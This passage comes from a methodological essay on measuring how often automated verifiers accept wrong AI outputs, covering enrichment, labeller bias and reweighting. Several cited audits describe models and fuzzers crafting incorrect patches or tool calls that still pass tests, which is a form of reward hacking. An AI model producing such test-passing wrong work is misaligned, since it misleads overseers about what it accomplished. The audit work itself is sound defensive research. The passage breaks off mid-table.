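*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Jaideep Ray) gives the clearest example of a rate that depends on the auditor's own choices. It tests deliberately faulty verifiers, each with a stricter counterpart, on simple arithmetic, small Python functions, and tool calls in JSON, a structured text format. A program called a fuzzer generated the outputs by applying mutations from a fixed list of categories. Each of ten random seeds had 200 arithmetic cases, 120 of them wrong, plus 500 tool calls and 100 programs, all wrong. The faulty verifiers had mean FPRs of 0.832 on arithmetic, 0.869 on tool calls and 0.557 on code. The strict versions accepted none of the wrong cases.

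The tool-call figure is the easiest to trace. Ray repaired that verifier one check at a time, and its FPR fell from 0.874 to 0.748, 0.374, 0.248, 0.124 and finally 0. Each value is within 0.2 percentage points of a multiple of 1/8, and Ray lists eight kinds of tool-call mutation. The natural explanation is that the eight kinds were about equally common and that the verifier accepted either all the cases of a kind or none. If so, the 0.87 is roughly the fraction of the kinds in Ray's generator that the verifier accepted. A generator with a different list would have given a different rate for the same verifier.

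The same dependence appears with a real verifier. Ray ran 100 of the arithmetic cases through math-verify, a widely used open-source answer checker. It accepted 10 of the 60 wrong ones, an FPR of 0.167. All ten belonged to a single category, in which the right value appears in the text but without the marked final answer that Ray's strict rules require. Math-verify accepted every case in that category. If the generator had produced 30 of these cases and the same 50 other wrong ones, the FPR would have been 30/80, or 0.375. Without the category, it would have been zero. Ray treats the ten as a mismatch between two definitions of an acceptable answer, and an auditor who cared only about the value might well label them correct.

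Ray then added a feedback loop, which kept every case that the faulty verifier accepted and the strict one rejected, and mutated those cases again. The share of such exploit candidates started at 0.513 for arithmetic, 0.888 for tool calls and 0.533 for code, and reached 1.000 for all three after one adaptive round. A loop that keeps only successful exploits will tend towards 1.000 whatever the verifier's FPR on ordinary outputs. The experiment showed that these exploits still work after small changes, which is useful to know when writing a repair.

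Low rates can mislead in the same way. The open-source validator jsonschema accepted none of 80 adversarial tool calls, but it failed to parse any of them, so the cases never reached the checks they were meant to test. Ray recommends reporting a verifier's FPR together with the share of cases it can parse. Ray also states that the generated cases do not model the outputs of a trained policy.

### How search effort and labels change the count

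Rajan audited SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems in which a submitted patch passes if the project's tests pass. For each of 49 tasks, a language model tried to write incorrect patches that would still pass. With one attempt per task, it succeeded on 9 tasks (18.4%). Two more rounds, in which the model could use the failure logs from the first, brought the total to 14. The first version of the paper, from June 2026, gives this as 28.5%, though 14/49 is closer to 28.6%.

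The share of tasks broken rose from 18.4% to 28.5% because the attacker had three attempts instead of one at the same test suites. No simple formula converts the rate for one number of attempts into the rate for another. If every task had the same 18.4% chance of being broken at each attempt, three attempts would have broken 1 − 0.816³, or 46% of them. The actual figure was much lower, presumably because some suites are easy to fool and others very hard. Later versions of the paper add a stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which could see 30 lines of the reference patch. It found exploits for 28 tasks in one run and for 35 in at least one of three runs.

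The later versions also correct the original count. The first version treated a patch as wrong because the model had been asked for a wrong patch. When Rajan compared the patches with the reference solutions, three of the 14 tasks turned out to have passed only with the correct fix. The rate for the same tasks therefore depends on the gold label as well as on the effort:

| What counts as an exploited task | Tasks out of 49 | Rate |
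|---|---|---|
| A supposedly wrong patch passes at the first attempt | 9 | 18.4% |
| A supposedly wrong patch passes within three rounds | 14 | 28.6% |
| The passing patch also behaves differently from the reference | 11 | 22.4% |
| A human reader also judges the patch to be a hack | 8 | 16.3% |
| The difference shows up on inputs that the problem statement mentions | 4 | 8.2% |

Gupta and Joshi's survey gives the uncorrected 28.5% and describes the patches as known to be incorrect. These rates may not hold for the whole benchmark, since the 49 tasks come from only two of its 12 software projects.

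All five rows count a task if any attempt on it succeeds, so the rates don't measure how many wrong rollouts the verifier would accept in training. Rajan provides a comparison for another benchmark, DeepSWE 1.1. Attacks succeeded on 9 of its 112 tasks (8.0%). Among 1,344 passing patches that five high-scoring models had actually submitted, Rajan confirmed 12 as wrong (0.9%). The comparison is rough because the second figure leaves out tasks that Rajan had already fixed or excluded, both figures are lower bounds, and language models made all the judgements. Still, it shows that the share of tasks someone can exploit can differ greatly from the share of accepted outputs that are wrong.

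### Counting distinct failures

Discovery yield counts distinct failures because repeated examples of one fault add little. Abrich's 42 confirmed false positives came from two loopholes, one in each benchmark. The 84 edited runs with unrequested changes therefore led to two distinct failures, and the 261 runs with missing or wrong work led to none. Ray's loop had a 100% success rate but kept returning to faults it had found in the previous round. Auditors can count two false positives as the same failure if a single repair to the verifier would stop both.

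In DeepSWE, attacks exposed roughly seven times as many faulty test suites per output examined as submitted patches did. Rajan attacked each task twice, and these about 224 attempts exposed 9 faulty suites, or one for every 25 attempts. The 1,344 submitted patches exposed 8, or one for every 168. But Rajan examined the submitted patches only on tasks that were not already fixed, so these 8 suites are apparently ones that the attacks had missed.

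Mutation again found different failures. Rajan corrupted the correct outputs for 40 scientific computing tasks in simple ways, such as rescaling values or shuffling rows, and found five graders that accepted clearly wrong results. None of the single-attempt attacks had succeeded on those five tasks. An auditor with a fixed labelling budget is therefore better off dividing it among several sources of cases than spending it all on the one that did best last time.

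### How expectations affect labellers

Every one of these cases needs a trustworthy gold label, but labellers may judge a batch differently if they expect it to contain many errors. Psychologists have studied this as the prevalence effect. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) varied how often a target was present in the images people searched. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports that searchers in that study missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half of the images, 16% when they appeared in 10%, and 30% when they appeared in 1%.

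Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested whether this happens to experts at work. Over nine months, they inserted 100 mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, into the normal workload of a hospital's breast-screening service. This was slow enough to keep cancer at about 1% of cases, and no radiologist reported recognising an inserted case. Later, six of the 14 radiologists read the same 100 images in one laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. False alarms rose from 20% in the clinic to 27% in the laboratory, but this difference was not statistically significant. Prevalence was not the only difference between the conditions, since the laboratory session was openly an experiment rather than real clinical work. Evans and colleagues argue that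 motivation can't explain the result, because radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic.

Other experiments found no effect on accuracy. In a 2003 laboratory study, David Gur and colleagues found that prevalence did not change the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well readers rank diseased cases above healthy ones. Readers can shift their threshold for calling a case diseased without changing this area. *The prevalence effect in a laboratory environment* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2007) reanalysed the data from the study's 14 readers and found that their confidence ratings did change with prevalence. Evans and colleagues consider this change consistent with a shift of threshold.

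Readers' expectations can matter even when the images stay the same, though here too the results conflict. Reed, Ryan and colleagues, in *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, gave 22 radiologists identical chest X-rays and different expectations of how many were abnormal. The radiologists' accuracy did not change, but they spent different amounts of time examining the images. *Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic Radiology Leads to Overcall* (2016), with 33 radiologists, found that higher expectations led readers to report too many abnormalities.

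Labellers expect flaws in a batch described as adversarial, and may call a doubtful output wrong. In a batch of ordinary accepted rollouts from a well-trained policy, flaws are rare and labellers may overlook some. At the miss rates that Evans and colleagues found, labellers would catch 35 of 50 flawed outputs that the verifier had accepted if they appeared in an ordinary batch, and 44 if they appeared in an adversarial one. The verifier would then appear to do worse on the enriched sample than on the representative one, even if it had treated both the same way.

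All of this evidence concerns people looking at images. The effect may be smaller for labellers who check proofs or run programs, because those tasks make it harder to decide quickly that nothing is wrong. Guarding against it still takes little effort, and the same precaution makes sense for language models that act as labellers, so their instructions should not mention that a batch is adversarial.

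### Why label errors gather in hard cases

Labellers make most of their mistakes on difficult outputs, which are the ones enrichment adds. But label errors would build up among apparent verifier failures even if they were random. Suppose a verifier accepts 380 of 400 correct rollouts and 18 of 600 wrong ones, for a true FPR of 3%. If the labeller gets 2% of rollouts wrong at random, about 8 of the 380 correct, accepted rollouts will be labelled "wrong" and look like false positives. The audit will then show around 25 false positives, of which 30% are labelling mistakes, and the measured FPR will be 4.2%, two fifths higher than the true rate.

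The same thing happened in a real audit. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of MBPP, a set of short programming problems, whose original tests accepted 15.3% of samples that a more extensive set of tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of those samples were actually wrong. The extended tests served as the gold label, but in the disputed cases they were wrong about as often as the original tests.

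### One blinded queue and second labels

The remedy for shifting thresholds is to put the representative and enriched samples into a single queue, in random order, and hide which is which. Labellers should see the prompt, the output and any reference material they need, but not the verifier's verdict, the stratum, the policy's pass rate on the prompt, or why the case was selected. Whatever threshold they settle on then applies to both samples. Blinding will be imperfect, since a response with no content looks suspicious wherever it appears, but a labeller who occasionally sees one among ordinary outputs has less reason to change standards for everything else.

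A mixed queue does not stop labellers from missing flaws. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and others tried several ways to reduce misses, including having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting extra test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. Interleaving makes the comparison between the samples fair, but accurate labels require other measures, mainly a second independent label on borderline cases.

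It is better to choose cases for the second label without using the verifier's verdict. In both samples, the first labeller marks each uncertain case, and a second labeller labels all of those and a random share of the rest. Rechecking only the outputs on which the verifier and the first labeller disagree can lower the measured error rate but never raise it, because it can remove apparent errors but misses every output where both made the same mistake.

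*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports an audit of SWE-Gym, a set of software tasks for training agents, that follows much of this advice. Two language models from different developers label the tasks, and neither is shown a task's pass rate or difficulty. A model that claims the tests reject correct work must also prove it by running an alternative patch that follows the problem statement but differs from the reference in the disputed detail. When the models disagree or are unsure, they usually review each other's patches and debate. Of 1,091 tasks judged to have this fault, both models confirmed 963, and the audit lists the other 128 as contested. Keeping contested cases separate is better than forcing a decision because the auditor can compute the error rate once with them counted as errors and once without.

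### What to record for each case

Five fields are enough to tell later users what a case can be evidence for.

| Field | What to enter | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Where the output came from, with the parent output if someone edited it and the number of attempts if someone searched for it | Training log |
| Stratum | The one group it belongs to, and the size of that group in the target population | Verifiers disagree; 2,000 outputs |
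| Sampling probability | The chance that this output had of selection, or "none" for a constructed case | 0.05 |
| Verifier version selected against | The exact code, test suite, model and settings whose verdicts or faults guided the selection | Checker commit and configuration file |
| Date | When the case entered the set, and the checkpoint that produced it | 7 October 2026; step 400 |

The sampling probability is the field people are most likely to fill in wrongly. For example, an auditor who labels all 60 stored exploits may enter 1. The correct entry is "none", because the probability refers to the target population and those 60 cases were not drawn at random from it.

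The version field needs to identify the verifier precisely enough for someone else to retrieve it. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, pins the dataset revision and, for one benchmark, the exact commit of the grading software, because the number of passes it can refute depends on the version it examines. A case selected against one version also puts that version at a disadvantage in any later comparison, so any team that reuses the case has to keep the version field with it.

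The record should also contain the full text of the output, because a pointer to a file is not a safe substitute. Rajan's repair experiments looked up exploits by their position in a results file, which a later run had overwritten. The experiments ran without an error message, but 19 of the 20 exploits they targeted were not the ones Rajan had verified.

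## How enrichment changes the measured rates

If an auditor pools the labels from a mixed audit set as though they came from one random sample, the measured rates depend on how many cases came from each stratum. To see the size of the distortion, suppose a training run has produced 100,000 rollouts in three strata and the true rates are known.

| Stratum | Rollouts | Gold-correct | Gold-wrong | TPR | FPR | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted |
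|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90,000 | 54,000 | 36,000 | 98% | 1% | 52,920 | 360 |
| Borderline | 9,000 | 4,500 | 4,500 | 80% | 20% | 3,600 | 900 |
| Matches an exploit pattern | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 90% | 80% | 90 | 720 |
| All | 100,000 | 58,600 | 41,400 | 96.6% | 4.8% | 56,610 | 1,980 |

The verifier accepts 58,590 rollouts, of which 56,610 are correct, so its precision is 96.6%. (Precision equals TPR here only because the verifier happens to make almost as many false negatives as false positives.)

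The auditor now labels 200 random rollouts from each stratum. Rounded to whole rollouts, the expected results are:

| Stratum | Gold-correct | Of these, accepted | Gold-wrong | Of these, accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 120 | 118 | 80 | 1 |
| Borderline | 100 | 80 | 100 | 20 |
| Matches an exploit pattern | 20 | 18 | 180 | 144 |
| Pooled | 240 | 216 | 360 | 165 |

The pooled FPR is 45.8% (165/360), nearly ten times the true rate. Pooled TPR is 90.0% (216/240) and pooled precision is 56.7% (216/381). Every label is correct and the rate within each stratum is accurate, so the error comes entirely from summing the counts across strata.

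### Why the pooled rates move

As with the easy and hard kinds of rollout earlier, an overall rate is a weighted average of the rates in the strata. If W is the number of gold-wrong rollouts and W₁, W₂ and so on are the numbers in each stratum, then

FPR = (W₁/W) × FPR₁ + (W₂/W) × FPR₂ + …

Precision is the same kind of average over the accepted rollouts.

In the example, the three strata make up 87.0%, 10.9% and 2.2% of the wrong rollouts in the population, but 22.2%, 27.8% and 50.0% of those in the audit. The exploit matches alone account for 40 of the 45.8 points of pooled FPR. For the same reason, math-verify's 10 false positives out of 60 depended on how many cases Ray's generator made in one category.

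The weights have to be each stratum's share of the wrong rollouts. The auditor knows the sizes of the strata (90%, 9% and 1%) without labelling anything, but using them as weights gives an FPR of 3.5% instead of 4.8%, because 90% of the rollouts in the exploit stratum are wrong, compared with only 40% in the ordinary one.

How far a rate moves depends on how much it differs between strata and on what the added cases contain. The next table adds cases to a random sample of 600 rollouts from the same population.

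| Sample | FPR | TPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 random rollouts | 4.8% | 96.6% | 96.6% |
| … plus 60 borderline | 6.4% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| … plus 200 borderline | 9.2% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| … plus 60 exploit matches | 18.2% | 96.5% | 86.2% |
| … plus 200 exploit matches | 36.4% | 96.2% | 69.6% |

Adding sixty exploit matches almost quadruples the measured FPR but barely affects TPR, because only about six of the matches are correct. Borderline cases change both rates, though less dramatically. Hard prompts should mainly lower TPR, since Zhou and colleagues found far more false negatives on hard problems than on easy ones.

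The audit also affects precision by changing the share of rollouts that are correct, from 58.6% to 40% in the three-stratum example. Using the true 58.6% in the precision formula with the pooled TPR and FPR gives 73.5%, still far below 96.6%, because the pooled FPR is also wrong.

### When the mix makes no difference

Since the weights add up to 1, an overall rate does not depend on the mix only when the rate is the same in every stratum. An auditor can use the audit's labels to check whether the rates are equal by tabulating accepted and rejected rollouts by stratum, with one table for gold-wrong rollouts and one for gold-correct rollouts, and running a chi-square test on each table. The test compares the observed counts with those expected if every stratum had the pooled rate.

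For the wrong rollouts in the example, the pooled rate predicts about 37, 46 and 83 acceptances, but the audit found 1, 20 and 144. The chi-square statistic is about 176. If the three strata had equal FPRs, it would exceed 6.0 only 5% of the time, so the FPRs plainly differ. For the correct rollouts, the statistic is about 20, which is also strong evidence of a difference. However, only two rejections are expected among the correct exploit matches, and the usual advice is to use Fisher's exact test when expected counts fall below about five. Both the chi-square test and Fisher's test assume independent labels. If the audit took several rollouts from each prompt, dividing the chi-square statistic by the design effect is a rough correction.

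A non-significant result does not show that the rates are equal. The verifier accepted 18 of the 20 correct exploit matches, which is compatible with a TPR from about 70% to 97%. With strata this small, it is more informative to calculate how far the overall rate could move if the true rates lay at the ends of their confidence intervals.

Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, use likelihood ratios to separate harmless variation from harmful variation. The likelihood ratio of an acceptance, TPR/FPR, is the factor by which an acceptance multiplies the odds that a rollout is correct. For a rejection, the ratio is (1 − TPR)/(1 − FPR). If TPR and FPR rise together in some group, these ratios may stay about the same, and a verdict is then as informative there as elsewhere. Elie and Coste call that a spectrum effect. They reserve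 "spectrum bias" for variation that also changes the likelihood ratios, which is a narrower use of "bias" than usual.

They applied the distinction to the Papanicolaou smear test in 1,781 women, with colposcopy and a biopsy of anything abnormal as the gold standard. The smear had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 76% in women who tested positive for human papillomavirus (HPV), compared with 64% and 93% in women who tested negative. The likelihood ratio of a positive smear was 4.0 in HPV-positive women and 9.3 in HPV-negative women, so HPV status caused bias in their sense. Age also affected sensitivity or specificity, but in routine readings it had no independent effect on the likelihood ratios.

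In the 100,000-rollout example, the likelihood ratio of an acceptance is 98 for ordinary rollouts, 4 for borderline ones and 1.1 for exploit matches. An acceptance in the exploit stratum is therefore almost no evidence of correctness, and the variation is harmful by any definition. But variation that Elie and Coste would call harmless can still distort an audit. If one stratum has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 9%, and another has 50% and 5%, an acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 10 in both, yet the pooled FPR can be anything from 5% to 9% depending on the mix. Their criterion suits someone interpreting a single verdict, but an auditor who wants to report an FPR should test whether the FPR itself varies between strata.

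In the smear study, specificity was slightly lower for smokers than for non-smokers (88% against 91%), but smoking dropped out of the model once it included HPV status, age and where the woman was tested. An auditor can use this kind of regression to find which of several related features, such as length, format and difficulty, is associated with the verifier's errors. Selecting cases on the other features can still change the measured rates. Adding more long outputs, for example, also adds more of whatever makes them hard, so the rates move even if length has no effect of its own.

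The gap in specificity between strata may also depend on what the person reading the test knows. In routine readings, specificity was 94% for women at ordinary screening and 60% for women at a referral clinic. When pathologists read the same slides without the clinical history and settled disagreements by consensus, it was 92% and 77%. Elie and Coste attribute the smaller gap to the removal of the history. A judge model could show a similarly exaggerated gap if its prompt mentions how difficult a task is.

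### What each way of selecting preserves

Whether enrichment changes a measured rate depends on the property the auditor uses to form the groups. The table gives the expected results for 600 labels from the 100,000 rollouts, assuming random sampling within each group.

| Groups formed by | Preserved | Changed | Example | FPR | TPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a random sample) | Everything | Nothing | 600 random rollouts | 4.8% | 96.6% | 96.6% |
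| Gold label | TPR, FPR | Precision | 100 correct, 500 wrong | 4.8% | 96.6% | 80.2% |
| Verdict | Precision; share of rejections that are mistaken | TPR, FPR | 500 accepted, 100 rejected | 15.1% | 99.0% | 96.6% |
| | | | 100 accepted, 500 rejected | 0.7% | 80.1% | 96.6% |
| Difficulty or output features | In general, only the rates within each group | All three overall rates | 200 from each stratum | 45.8% | 90.0% | 56.7% |
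| The verifier's own error | No usable rate | All three | 300 verifier errors, 300 correct verdicts | 54.9% | 54.0% | 54.2% |

The pattern follows from the two-by-two table of verdicts and gold labels. Selecting on the gold label rescales whole columns, which changes precision but not TPR or FPR. Selecting on the verdict rescales whole rows, which changes TPR and FPR but not precision. Neither changes the diagnostic odds ratio, because rescaling a row or column multiplies the ratio's numerator and denominator by the same factor. The ratio is about 566 in the population and in the gold-label and verdict examples, but it falls to about 11 when the auditor takes 200 cases from each stratum.

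Selecting cases by whether the verifier got them wrong is different because all three rates compare a count of mistakes with a count of right verdicts. An auditor who chooses how many of each to include therefore largely sets the rates. If a set contains only known mistakes, as collections of past failures nearly do, FPR is 100% and TPR and precision are both zero for any verifier.

Medical guidance has similar rules. *Guidance of development, validation, and evaluation of algorithms for populating health status* covers algorithms that infer from health records whether a patient has a condition, a task somewhat like a verifier's. It warns that sampling patients by their gold-standard status often biases the predictive values, and that sampling them by the algorithm's result can bias sensitivity and specificity.

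Random sampling within the groups is essential. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* traces the problems of ordinary case-control studies to how investigators sample cases and controls, and suggests a nested design, which takes both from one defined group of patients, as a possible remedy. Auditors face the same problem when they use reference solutions as their correct outputs. These solutions are tidier than the policy's own correct rollouts, so a TPR measured on them will probably be too high.

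Excluding cases can also turn selection by gold label into selection by difficulty. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, a study of how well doctors read scans with and without software, included all 129 eligible malignant lesions and a random 129 of the benign ones. It rightly advises caution about the predictive values. Its sensitivity and specificity apply only to lesions that met the entry rules, which required a solid lesion of at least 5 mm and a definitive diagnosis. An auditor who drops every output on which the labellers cannot agree applies a similar rule, and removes many of the cases the verifier is most likely to get wrong.

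### An audit split by verdict

In the audit of counterexample verifiers by Zouak and colleagues, the annotator agreed with 99 of 101 acceptances and 74 of 76 rejections. These verifiers are short programs, one for each false theorem, that check whether a proposed counterexample works. The researchers describe the 177 outputs as "split by the verifier's own verdict", but they do not state whether they fixed these counts in advance or drew outputs at random. If they drew at random, the FPR can be calculated directly: 2 + 74 = 76 outputs were wrong and the verifiers accepted 2 of them, or 2.6%. If they fixed the split, only precision (98.0%) and the share of rejections that were mistaken (2.6%) can be generalized to the outputs they sampled from.

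The paper's other results suggest that the audit over-represents accepted outputs. On the same held-out problems, the verifiers accepted an average of 48.5%, 46.3% and 34.2% of the outputs from the three training configurations. The audit took 85, 61 and 31 outputs from these configurations, so a random draw should have included about 80 accepted ones. It included 101, about three standard deviations more. This is not conclusive, because the acceptance rates come from one output per problem, generated without random sampling, and the audit may have used other outputs.

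On either reading, the published "false-accept rate" of 2.0% is a share of acceptances, not an FPR. Combining the audit with an acceptance rate of about 45% gives an FPR a little under 2%. The two figures are close only because the verifiers accept nearly half of these outputs.

The headline accuracy of 97.7% (173 out of 177) hardly depends on the split between acceptances and rejections. It is the average of the 98.0% among acceptances and the 97.4% among rejections, weighted by the number of each, and those two rates are almost equal.

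The four disputed verdicts show how much the rejection figure depends on the gold label. One mistakenly accepted counterexample did not contradict the theorem's conclusion, and the other used a malformed mathematical object. In one mistaken rejection, the model had correctly answered that no counterexample existed. In the other, the counterexample was valid, but the model had written "Matrix" instead of "sympy.Matrix" because the prompt described the format wrongly. Zouak and colleagues also mention several rejections with correct mathematics and the same sort of naming error, which the annotator counted as correct rejections. Only nine of the 76 rejections have written notes, so the number of such cases is unknown. If five of these answers were counted as correct, the share of mistaken rejections would rise from 2.6% to 9.2%.

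### An audit of rejections only

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) checked 150 public software-agent runs that had been graded as failures. The runs came from five benchmarks whose verifiers are mostly scripts that inspect an answer, a web page or the final state of a machine. Two language models labelled every run, and two groups of people independently labelled 104 of them. According to the final labels, 23 of the 150 rejections were wrong (15.3%; 95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%).

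| Benchmark | Rejections checked | Agent had succeeded | Task was broken | Wrong rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 15.3% |

Of the two kinds of wrong rejection, only rejecting a run in which the agent succeeded lowers a verifier's true positive rate (TPR). In one WebArena run, the agent correctly listed the five posts that the task asked for, but the run was marked as a failure, which is a false negative. An OSWorld task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. No agent could have completed it, so the rejection is unfair to the agent but does not reduce TPR. Only the 16 runs in which the agent had succeeded, 10.7% of the total, count as false negatives.

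Even the 10.7% is a share of rejected runs, not a false negative rate. The false negative rate, 1 − TPR, is a share of all successful runs, including those that the verifier accepted. If every acceptance is right and the verifier accepts 10% of an agent's runs, a 10.7% share of mistaken rejections means that it rejects 49% of the successful runs. At an acceptance rate of 50% it rejects 9.6% of them, and at 80% it rejects 2.6%. The same audit result could therefore come from a verifier that rejects about half of a weak agent's successful runs or from one that rejects very few of a strong agent's.

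The overall 15.3% also depends on quotas. Dong and colleagues set a target number of runs for each benchmark and, within most benchmarks, took runs from the different agents in turn. For a developer training on tasks from only one of the five benchmarks, the corresponding estimate would be between 0% and 21.7%. However, the audit is too small to establish that the benchmarks really differ. A chi-square test on the last column gives about 6.1, below the 9.5 needed for significance with five groups, and several expected counts are under five. Even WorkArena's 0 out of 24 is compatible with a rate of up to about 12%. The researchers advise against treating the figures for single benchmarks as calibrated estimates.

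Enrichment also affected Dong and colleagues' measure of agreement between labellers. The 104 runs that people reviewed included all 74 on which the two language models had disagreed about the verdict or the reason for a failure, plus 30 on which they had agreed. The models gave the same verdict on 92.7% of all 150 runs, which implies that they gave different verdicts on 11. All 11 are among the 104 reviewed runs, so agreement on the verdict there is only 89.4%. Dong and colleagues therefore describe the agreement figures for the 104 runs as results from a stress set, not estimates for the whole population.

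The sample contains no acceptances, so it cannot be used to calculate FPR or precision. The researchers acknowledge this, as does Abrich when citing them. The gap matters most for WorkArena, which had the best result of the five. Its form verifier accepted all 36 of Abrich's edited runs with an unrequested field filled in. An audit of rejections could not have found this error.

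## Reweighting the sample to a representative rate

Inverse-probability weighting can recover the verifier's ordinary error rates from an enriched audit if the auditor knows how likely each labelled output was to enter the sample. An output that had a 1 in 450 chance of selection stands for 450 outputs in the target population, so the auditor counts it 450 times.

### The weighted estimate

Each output's weight is 1 divided by its sampling probability. The error rates then use sums of weights in place of counts:

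FPR = total weight of the gold-wrong outputs that the verifier accepted / total weight of all gold-wrong outputs

TPR is the weight of the accepted gold-correct outputs divided by the weight of all gold-correct outputs. Precision is the weight of the accepted gold-correct outputs divided by the weight of all accepted outputs.

In the 100,000-rollout example, the auditor labelled 200 rollouts from each stratum. The weights are therefore 90,000/200 = 450 for ordinary rollouts, 9,000/200 = 45 for borderline ones and 1,000/200 = 5 for exploit matches. Each cell below gives the audit count, then the weighted count.

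| Stratum | Weight | Wrong and accepted | All wrong | Correct and accepted | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 450 | 1 → 450 | 80 → 36,000 | 118 → 53,100 | 120 → 54,000 |
| Borderline | 45 | 20 → 900 | 100 → 4,500 | 80 → 3,600 | 100 → 4,500 |
| Matches an exploit pattern | 5 | 144 → 720 | 180 → 900 | 18 → 90 | 20 → 100 |
| All | | 165 → 2,070 | 360 → 41,400 | 216 → 56,790 | 240 → 58,600 |

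The weighted FPR is 2,070/41,400 (5.0%), the weighted TPR is 56,790/58,600 (96.9%), and the weighted precision is 96.5%. In the same order, the true values are 4.8%, 96.6% and 96.6%, while the unweighted audit gave 45.8%, 90.0% and 56.7%. The weighted estimates differ slightly from the true values because the counts were rounded to whole rollouts. For example, the expected number of false positives in the ordinary stratum is 0.8, and the table has 1.

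A weighted sum of this kind is called a Horvitz-Thompson estimate, after the statisticians who published it in 1952. Dividing 2,070 by the known total of 100,000 rollouts gives an estimate that the verifier wrongly accepts 2.07% of all rollouts. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many repeated audits. To get the FPR, we divide instead by the number of wrong rollouts, which is unknown and must also be estimated. The resulting ratio of two weighted sums, called a Hájek estimate, has a slight bias that shrinks as the sample grows. *Don't Match the Noise* (2026), which deals with audits of noisy measurements, uses this ratio in its experiments because it varies less than the plain weighted sum when small sampling probabilities produce large weights. In *In Search of an Entity Resolution OASIS*, Marchant and Rubinstein (2017) prove that the weighted ratios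 for precision and recall converge on the true values.

The weights cancel when a rate uses only one stratum. *Dear Algo* (2026) describes an audit of a judge model that rates items in a recommendation system as relevant, partly relevant or irrelevant. Only 2,212 of the 48,876 logged verdicts were "irrelevant", so the auditors oversampled the "partly relevant" and "irrelevant" verdicts. The share of "relevant" verdicts that humans agree with needs no weights because it depends only on the "relevant" stratum, but any figure that combines the strata needs them.

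Errors in the rates carry over into whatever someone calculates from them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a judge's error rates to work out how many outputs are really correct:

true share correct = (share accepted − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

The verifier in the example accepts 58.6% of rollouts. The formula gives the share of correct rollouts as 58.3% with the weighted rates, close to the true 58.6%, and as 28.9% with the unweighted rates. Lee and colleagues show that their estimate stays unbiased when the labelled set and the test set differ, as long as TPR and FPR are the same in both. Enriching by difficulty changes both rates, so the auditor has to apply the weights first.

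### What the weights require

Reweighting requires that every output in the target population had some chance of selection. If the auditor's script skipped truncated rollouts, weighting the remaining rollouts cannot represent them, just as Einhauser and colleagues could not recover their borderline sera by weighting the others. An auditor who discovers such a gap can either sample the missing group or redefine the target population to exclude it and report that exclusion.

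The sampling probabilities must also be right. If the auditor mistakenly gives the exploit matches a weight of 45 instead of 5, the estimated FPR rises from 5.0% to 16.1%. Adding up the weights of all 600 labelled rollouts would catch this error, because the total should equal the population size of 100,000 but would be 108,000. This check would not catch an auditor who took the first 200 borderline outputs in the log instead of 200 at random, because the weights would still have the right total even though the assumed sampling probabilities were wrong.

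Cases that nobody can label break the second condition less visibly. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) investigated whether people in a face-recognition test set also appear in the training data. A program flagged suspected matches, and the researchers inspected 100 of them. They took ten from each of six bands of similarity score, then 20 more from each of the two bands nearest the cut-off, where they expected the most mistakes. They then averaged the confirmed share across the bands, weighting each band by its number of flags. They dropped any case in which the training image showed no usable face, but the band sizes still include such cases. The estimate therefore assumes that flags nobody could judge are right as often as the others in their band. An auditor who drops disputed outputs makes the same assumption about the verifier, and because each ordinary rollout has a weight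 of 450, a few disputed ones can change the answer.

### Outputs eligible by two routes

An order of priority that puts each output in exactly one stratum avoids most difficulties. But the auditor may already have drawn two separate samples that overlap, say one from hard prompts and one from matches to an exploit pattern. If an output had a chance a of selection in the first draw and b in the second, and the draws were independent, its chance of entering the audit at all was

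a + b − a × b.

If two independent draws have 5% and 20% chances of picking an output, the chance that at least one picks it is 24%, so its weight is about 4.2. This weight applies to every output that was eligible for both draws, whichever one picked it, and an output picked by both still counts once. The auditor therefore has to check whether each labelled output was eligible for each draw. The usual mistake is to record only which draw picked an output, which would give some of these outputs a weight of 20.

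Drawing the second sample only from items not in the first is often easier. *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (2026), a study of how companies describe their use of AI, began with 200 hand-labelled passages chosen to include many that a model had marked positive or had probably missed. The researchers then set those 200 aside and drew 800 at random, within 150 groups, from the other 26,079. They weighted each of the 800 by the inverse of its probability of selection and gave each of the original 200 a weight of one, since those passages now represent only themselves.

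This works no matter how the first outputs were chosen, provided that they belong to the target population and the auditor keeps all of them. For example, if someone had already hand-picked and labelled 50 of the 1,000 exploit matches, the auditor could give each of those 50 a weight of 1, then draw a random 200 from the other 950 and give each a weight of 4.75 (950/200).

### Why the rate is least certain where the audit found least

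Of the 165 false positives in the example, 144 came from the exploit stratum and one from the ordinary stratum. That single error has more influence on the weighted FPR than any other finding in the audit:

| False positives among the 80 wrong ordinary rollouts | Weighted FPR | Chance of this result |
|---|---|---|
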